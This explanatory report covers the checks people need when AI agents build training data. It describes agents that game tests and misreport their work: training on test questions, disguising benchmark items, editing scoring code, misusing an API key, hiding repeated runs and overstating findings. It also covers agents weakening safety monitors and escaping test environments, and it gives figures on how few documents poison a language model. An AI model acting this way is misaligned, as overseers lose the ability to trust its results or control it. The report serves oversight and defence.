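The reviewer should read some of the answers before comparing scores. The research group Epoch AI gave agents tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. The agent set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A trial of training data could go wrong in the same way. A new data set might seem worse only because it teaches longer answers, which the limit cuts off. Counting empty and cut-off answers takes a few lines of code, and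 reading the grading code would catch faults like those in the Hugging Face experiment.

Agents' summaries of their own research also need checking. Owen and Bye (2026) subtitled their article *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They report a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents achieved at most 15% of that technique's gains.

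### A test the agent has never seen

An agent that can run a test many times will fit the data to that test, even if it breaks no rules. The final score should therefore come from questions the agent has never had access to, kept on a machine it can't reach. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an account of agents that improve their own prompts, shows why a separate machine is needed. In early runs, the agents' workspace still held the output of previous evaluations, and some of them read the answers there.

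Public tests are a poor choice for this purpose because their questions may already be in the base model's pretraining data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company dropped a well-known test of software repair partly for this reason. Every leading model it checked could reproduce original human-written fixes from the test.

The useful comparison is between gains. Suppose training raises a model's score by 30 points on the agent's test and by 12 on the hidden one, and each test has 400 questions. The choice of questions gives each of the four scores a standard error of at most 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the two gains is at most

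1.96 · √4 · 2.5 ≈ 10 points

The actual difference is 18 points, which is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. The agent may have leaked test questions into the data or fitted the data too closely to one style of question. Either way, the data is less useful than you would expect from the agent's score.

A hidden test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the reviewer reports the score after each rejection and the agent resubmits 20 times, the agent is choosing data based on that score. The reviewer can slow this down by reporting only pass or fail, and can avoid it by keeping a second hidden test for the final decision.

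### Rule-breaking in PostTrainBench

Some misconduct leaves the data looking normal, so the reviewer also has to examine how the agent worked. PostTrainBench is a good source of examples because its agents worked unsupervised under written rules. When Rank and colleagues tested a new group of agents, their audit flagged five of them a total of 23 times for training on test data. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only agent in the group with no such flags. The table includes these cases and two other kinds of violation.

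| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Loading a test as training data | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. |
| Passing off test questions as new examples | Claude Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and added `_custom` to the function names. |
| Writing data to fit particular test questions | Opus 4.6 listed its model's BFCL failures by question number and wrote examples aimed at them. |
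| Submitting a ready-made model | Kimi K2.5 handed in the official Qwen3-1.7B after its own training had failed. |
| Using an API key without permission | GPT-5.1 Codex Max used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write training data. |

Rank and colleagues report one case of each of the last two. In the case involving an API key (a code that lets a program use a paid service), the researchers had supplied the key, though their abstract refers to keys that agents "find". It was there so that the scoring script could call an OpenAI model, and they had forbidden any other use. About two and a half hours into the job, the agent noted in its reasoning that the rule prevented it from generating data with the key. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway without mentioning the rule. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

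Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and eight of them were for HumanEval. It attempted HumanEval only 12 times, so if each flag is a separate run, it broke the rule in two thirds of them. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem to be better at finding ways to cheat, but the counts support this only weakly. Opus went through the 28 jobs three times, while Kimi K2.5 went through them once and cheated on four different tests. Kimi therefore cheated in at least 14% of its runs, the same rate as Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second-best agent in the results, had no flags.

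#### How the judge caught them

The judge was GPT-5.1 Codex running in the Codex harness. Its prompt described each run's code as a student's work. The judge had to decide whether the student had trained on any test data and whether the student had used a model other than the permitted one. If it was unclear whether the training data overlapped with the test, the judge was instructed to treat the data as disallowed. It wrote a one-line verdict on each question.

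The agents often left comments that made their violations easy to catch. MiniMax M2.5 wrote in its script that it was repeating the data "to overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 labelled some of its examples "EXACT BFCL sample", and Kimi K2.5 explained in its code that it would submit the official model. An agent that left no such comments would be harder to catch, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have missed some violations and flagged some conduct that was allowed.

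The judge's prompt also didn't cover API keys. The evidence for that violation came from the agent's reasoning and commands, so a reviewer needs those logs as well as the finished code. The key's bill is a useful independent record because it shows calls that the scoring script didn't make.

#### What later versions changed

In early versions with simpler prompts, one agent edited the scoring software to raise its own score, and another downloaded an official model instead of training the base one. In response, Rank and colleagues wrote more explicit rules and added the judge. According to the project's website, they also repeated affected runs by five agents in March 2026 because agents had edited the chat template, the set of markers around each turn of a conversation.

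Agents don't always conceal similar tricks. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with the wrong template, then changed the model's declared type so the scoring script would use a matching template. It described the change in its final message, but a reviewer who read only the score would have missed it.

Explicit rules seem to help prevent cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports an experiment in which researchers removed PostTrainBench's four rules against specific kinds of cheating. In one run, Opus 4.6 then trained on the test set. In another, it inspected the test questions and changed the training data to suit them. The experiment had too few runs to give a reliable rate of cheating.

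A rule in a prompt works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. Software can enforce most of these rules. The scoring code can run on a separate machine, the API key can be restricted to that machine, and a script can compare the submitted weights with those of the official model.

### Poisoned data

An agent can follow every rule and still deliver data that somebody else has tampered with. Data poisoning means planting material in a data set to change what a model learns from it. This can create a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when its input contains a particular phrase. Web data is exposed to poisoning because anyone can publish a page that a crawler might collect.

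Existing data sets are exposed too if they consist of links. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that popular image collections contained links to expired domains. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in such a collection. A hash recorded when the collection was new would show whether an image had since changed.

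Poisoning a model takes surprisingly few documents. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, while 100 didn't work reliably. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training tokens.

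If poisoning depended on the share of poisoned text, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the share that worked on the smallest model. It needed fewer, and a likely reason is that the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean documents gives the model almost no evidence against the planted association. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. The experiment tested a fairly harmless behaviour, and it doesn't show that the same number of documents would be enough for more complicated behaviour or much larger models.

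Reading a random sample of documents would almost never catch poisoning on this scale. At 1,000 tokens a document, the largest model's data would contain about 260 million documents, so roughly one in a million would be poisoned. A sample of 300 would have about a 0.03% chance of including one. Searching the data, as a reviewer would for leaked test questions, doesn't help either, because the reviewer doesn't know what phrase to look for.

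Adding clean data does not reliably fix a poisoned dataset. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own could create a hidden backdoor in small models when mixed with clean, contrasting data. A reviewer who tested each source separately might therefore miss a problem that appears only when the sources are combined. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026), in Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed more generally that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

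The record of origins is therefore a useful defence. A reviewer can use it to limit how much data comes from unknown publishers, and if a trial model behaves strangely, the developer can remove one source at a time and retrain to find the cause. Behavioural tests should use a model trained on the final mixture, though they can find a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger.

### Letting an agent approve its own data

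An agent could run most of these checks itself, but there is evidence against letting it make the final decision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on Epoch's own work in November. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Greater ability may not remove this bias. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more advanced models were not reliably less biased towards their own output, and were sometimes more biased.

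Even a modest bias towards its own writing can change which examples an agent keeps. Suppose an agent chooses between a human-written example and its own version for each of 10,000 prompts. On a ten-point scale, the difference in quality is equally likely to be anywhere from two points in the agent's favour to two points in the person's. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. If the agent rates its own version half a point too high, it also chooses that version whenever the human one is better by less than half a point. That happens in an eighth of the pairs, so the agent would discard 1,250 better examples, and its own writing would make up 62.5% of the set.

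Rereading the set wouldn't expose the error, because the agent would apply the same bias again. A trial run might not expose it either if the agent also grades the trained model's answers. Tech Times mentions a related problem called preference leakage, in which a judge favours the output of models trained on its own writing. A model trained on the agent's examples will tend to write like the agent, so it may score higher than it deserves.

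Using a judge from another model family removes the most direct form of the bias, but the agent can still learn what that judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser that detected that its judge gave extra weight to certain keywords. It rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

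The reviewer should therefore test any judge against human decisions on enough examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that researchers adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 12 of 15 cases, or 80%. On the full set of 54, agreement was only 51.9%. The result on 15 cases had shown very little, because it is consistent with a true rate from about 52% to 96%. With 200 fresh examples, the margin of error around 80% would be about 5.5 percentage points. For a judge of training data, many of those examples should be pairs in which people preferred the human version, with the authorship hidden, because a biased judge gets these wrong.

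## What people still have to do

One reason for a person to approve the finished data is that the agent is biased towards its own writing. People also do the tasks that the agent can't yet do well enough, and those that a law, a contract or the project's own rules forbid it to do even if it could. They may also prefer to make some decisions themselves, however good the agent becomes.

People will still have to do whatever a model isn't allowed to do, however capable it becomes. In the Hugging Face mixture experiment, for example, the agent found the faulty graders, but people had to arrange the rescoring because the team had locked the scoring code. The lock made sense, because an agent that can edit its grader can also raise its own score.

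The table lists the steps of the job in order. "Ability" means that agents can't yet do the step reliably, "permission" means that somebody would have to change a rule or law before agents could do it, and "choice" means that people want to make the decision themselves.

| Step | What people still do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what data is needed | choose what the model should be good at | choice |
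| | turn a vague aim, such as admitting doubt, into a test | ability |
| Collect material | open accounts, buy licences and sign contracts | permission |
| Turn files into clean text | judge whether an edit has changed a medical or legal meaning | ability |
| Remove copies | approve the settings for the full data set, where small trials mislead | ability |
| Remove test questions | keep the private tests and compare the data with them | permission |
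| Choose examples | suggest methods outside the agent's narrow search | ability |
| Set the mixture | decide how far one skill may fall so that another can rise | choice |
| Write missing data | supply expert knowledge and grade answers that no program can check | ability |
| Train a trial model | pay for the computing and set its limit | permission |
| | build and repair the locked training and scoring code | permission |
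| Check the finished set | accept or reject the data | ability |
| | answer for the data in law | permission |
| Use the finished set | decide whether to train a full-size model on it | choice |

Some tasks could move to another category. Acceptance is listed under "ability" because current models favour their own output, but a company might still leave that decision to people even if the bias disappeared.

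### Setting the goal and the tests

In ParetoRSI-Gym, one agent's data raised a model's medicine score by 14.8 points and lowered its mathematics score by 4.3. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the model is for. If a point in medicine is worth v and a point in mathematics is worth m, the change is worth

14.8v − 4.3m

Losing points in mathematics to gain points in medicine is worthwhile here as long as a point in mathematics is worth less than about 3.4 times a point in medicine. A hospital would probably accept the trade, but a company making a mathematics tutor would not. An agent can do the calculation, but people have to decide how much a point in each subject is worth.

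Writing the test can be harder than choosing the goal. A script can mark a function call, but a company that wants its model to admit doubt more often has no ready-made script. It has to collect questions at the edge of what the model knows, decide which doubts are reasonable, and agree how to mark a hedged answer. If hedged answers are marked too generously, the model will learn to hedge everything. An agent can draft the questions and the marking rules, but someone who knows the purpose of the test has to check that a high score would reflect the behaviour the company wants.

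AISI's primer describes a division of work in which people set priorities and judge results. Data work would be divided in much the same way. An agent might suggest collecting more contract law data, run a trial and report a gain of two points. People would then decide whether contract law was worth the effort and whether a two-point gain justified a larger run.

OpenAI found the same pattern when it sorted the tokens from its researchers' coding agents by type of work. Between January and August 2026, the agents did more of every kind of research work, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output. Token counts probably understate the amount of planning, since a decision takes far fewer words than the program that carries it out.

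### How often agents need help

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often research agents finish a task alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates, which group tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March (%) | Completed unaided in October (%) |
|---|---|---|
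| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. This figure isn't directly comparable with the November figures, which also include failed tasks.

Preparing a data set usually takes several tasks of this size. Suppose it takes five, each with a 46% chance of success without help. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the agent completes all five alone is

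0.46⁵ ≈ 2%

On average, 2.7 of the five would need a person's help. The help may be brief, such as pointing out that a filter has removed all the tables, but someone has to be available and notice the problem.

None of these rates is specific to building data sets. OpenAI's September report uses a list of research activities from Epoch AI that puts code and data sets in the same phase, "Build". The November estimates for particular kinds of work range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The rate for data work could be almost anywhere in that range, because data work includes tasks similar to both. Checking a log for failed downloads resembles monitoring, while building a pipeline for billions of pages is more like writing the code that runs models, because it has to fit into a large existing system.

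The rise since March may also overstate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, and people will stop assigning tasks once they learn that agents fail at them. Researchers' accounts are mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

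Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then analysed how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

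By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude supplied the ratings, so they may reflect the bias that models show when they judge their own output.

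Both companies also choose what to publish. The workshop report from Georgetown's CSET warned in January 2026 that public evidence on the automation of AI research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary" disclosures. The figures are still informative, and they consistently show that agents do much of the work and people are still involved in most of it.

### Inventing a method

Agents have done well at data preparation mostly by applying methods that people invented, such as MinHash, quality classifiers and selection by loss. InnovationEval, which Epoch AI released in October 2026, tests whether agents can invent methods themselves. It covers training techniques, so it provides only indirect evidence about data preparation.

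Owen and Bye report that Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The existing technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the recent paper describing SDPO, and neither could use the internet.

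Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure was 15%. That improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its repeats out entirely. In data work, the same practice would make a useless filter look effective, so a person has to count the attempts behind any reported gain.

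Knowing the published method helped the models less than one might expect. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by rebuilding part of the method without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and it also fell short of the published score. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

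The best policy in Curation-Bench came from an agent that had to adapt a published method on every try, which suggests that agents are strongest at applying known methods. But those methods were fairly simple to program. With a more complicated method, a developer should have the agent reproduce the published result on the original data before it works on a new pool.

InnovationEval measured agents against a single invention, and they may do better on others. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's Codex agent had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

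### Building and repairing the infrastructure

Besides building the tools and freezing the training and scoring code, Hugging Face set up a small monitoring program for its mixture experiment. Every 30 minutes, the program started any waiting jobs and checked on running ones. Each of the agent's sessions could last up to two hours.

The monitoring program stopped the whole loop if the frozen code changed or if three training runs failed in a row. It also warned the team about any change to the frozen code. Each full run took 304 H100-hours, so consecutive failures could use at most 912 H100-hours, about 8% of the budget, before the loop stopped. When the harness itself broke, people stopped the loop and repaired it.

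Even with the code frozen, the agent had access to both the test questions and the question-writing tool, so it could have copied test questions and attached them to new images. This did not affect the results, because the agent never put data from that tool into a mixture. The team suggests that a supervising model could inspect every request to the tool in future.

Agents can already do much of the repair work when people allow it. OpenAI's staff say that coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it, so the engineer only had to approve the change.

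Incidents at OpenAI give good reasons to keep that approval. According to an October OpenAI incident report mentioned by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used in training and restored it with tighter restrictions.

People can't review every action, so software has to select what they see. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks and sends roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000, to people. The value of the human review depends on how well the software ranks the flagged transcripts.

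### Paying for computing and signing contracts

The Hugging Face agent's budget was worth about $33,000 at $3 an H100-hour. An agent with a payment card could rent that much computing itself, but the organisation that owns the card still has to decide how much the work is worth. It should set a spending limit in its account with the cloud provider, where the agent can't change it.

The agents can also be expensive to run. Using the prices it charges customers, OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day. Its researchers seem to value the agents highly. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median respondent was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep them.

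Developers also pay for data that no crawler can collect. TIME, for example, has agreed to give OpenAI access to its archives. An agent could find the right publisher, estimate how many useful articles it holds and draft the request. But a person with authority to act for the developer has to agree with the publisher on who may use the text, for how long, and what happens if a model repeats an article word for word.

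Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviews it. The contract binds the person or company that uses the system. An agent that clicks "I agree" on a data site may commit its developer to terms that nobody at the company has read. The agent's ability to form a contract is not evidence that it is independent, and the risk to the developer is a reason not to let it accept terms.

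### Copyright and disclosure

Responsibility for the finished data also falls on the developer. American courts have not settled when a company may train on copyrighted work without permission. The Rio Times summarised the position in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), and three cases matter most here:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. The ruling did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies, and Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion.
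- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, another California judge also found fair use, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. The judge added that such copying will often be illegal.
- In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (September 2026), a federal appeals court ruled that a company had no fair-use defence for training a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the decision doesn't settle the question for language models.

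How an agent gets a copy of a work matters, as well as how it uses that copy. A bought book and a pirated one can contain the same words, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish them. The agent therefore has to record the source of each copy when collecting it. A lawyer then has to judge the uncertain cases, such as whether a new model will compete with the publications in its training data.

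Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The company must also have a policy for respecting copyright, including the machine-readable notices that owners can use to reserve their rights. These duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

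The Commission's template for the summary covers public data sets, data obtained from other companies, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. For crawled text, the developer has to list the top 10% of internet domains by how much content it took from each. An agent that had crawled 40,000 domains could produce the list of 4,000 with a short script if it had saved the address of every page. But with only the cleaned text, nobody could reconstruct the list reliably.

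This duty mostly doesn't apply to small fine-tuning jobs. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A ten-hour job on one chip uses far less than that.

When an agent causes harm, the authorities pursue the company behind it. California's case against OpenAI concerns at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, AI agents escaped their testing environments. The state is asking a court to order the company to introduce safeguards. A developer could face a similar claim if its agent collected data unlawfully.

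### What developers still buy from people

Developers no longer need people to write most of their training data, and today's datasets are so large that few could afford it. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average and over $1.5 million a day in total. At that hourly rate, paying people to spend ten minutes on each of the 3.7 million conversations used to fine-tune Apertus 1.5 would cost about $52 million.

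Developers still pay for smaller amounts of material that a model can't reliably supply for itself:

- **Private knowledge.** Experts know how people in their field do a job, including steps that nobody has written down. OpenAI states that it trained its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini partly on data from outside partners and on material that users, human trainers and researchers had provided.
- **Difficult tests.** PhD scientists wrote the questions in the research tier of FrontierScience, an OpenAI test in physics, chemistry and biology.
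- **Long tasks with working graders.** *EdgeBench* (2026) contains 134 tasks that each keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours, and it records an average of 57.2 hours of expert effort per task.
- **Independent judgements.** Developers need human decisions to find out whether a model that grades answers is accurate.

At Mercor's average rate, the expert time recorded for EdgeBench would cost about $4,900 a task, or $650,000 for the whole set. That is expensive for 134 tasks, but many models can attempt each one many times. A mistake in a task's grader affects every attempt, so careful work is worth paying for.

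Checking a judge costs much less. If an expert needs five minutes to compare two answers, 200 comparisons take about 17 hours and cost roughly $1,400.

Demand for human work will probably keep moving away from anything a program can check. A developer has little reason to buy examples of simple function calls or routine algebra when an agent can write them and test every answer, but more reason to pay a tax lawyer to explain why a plausible answer would fail in practice.

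### Decisions people choose to keep

OpenAI's staff still decide whether to pause work on a model. In July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Measures of data quality would not have led an agent to recommend this pause, because the reason for it was unrelated to the data.

In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model. The following week, the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. People who want to slow a project down therefore have to decide what happens to its chips as well as its data.

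OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants such decisions to extend beyond single companies. He has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

AISI warns that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation shapes the next more, and progress could become too fast for people to assess risks and test protections. This applies directly to training data, because a model that chooses its successor's examples also influences how the successor will behave, perhaps in ways that no test covers. Reading 300 random examples before approving a dataset takes a person about two and a half hours, at 30 seconds each. One of Hugging Face's trial runs took 38 hours, so a project can keep at least this check without losing much time.
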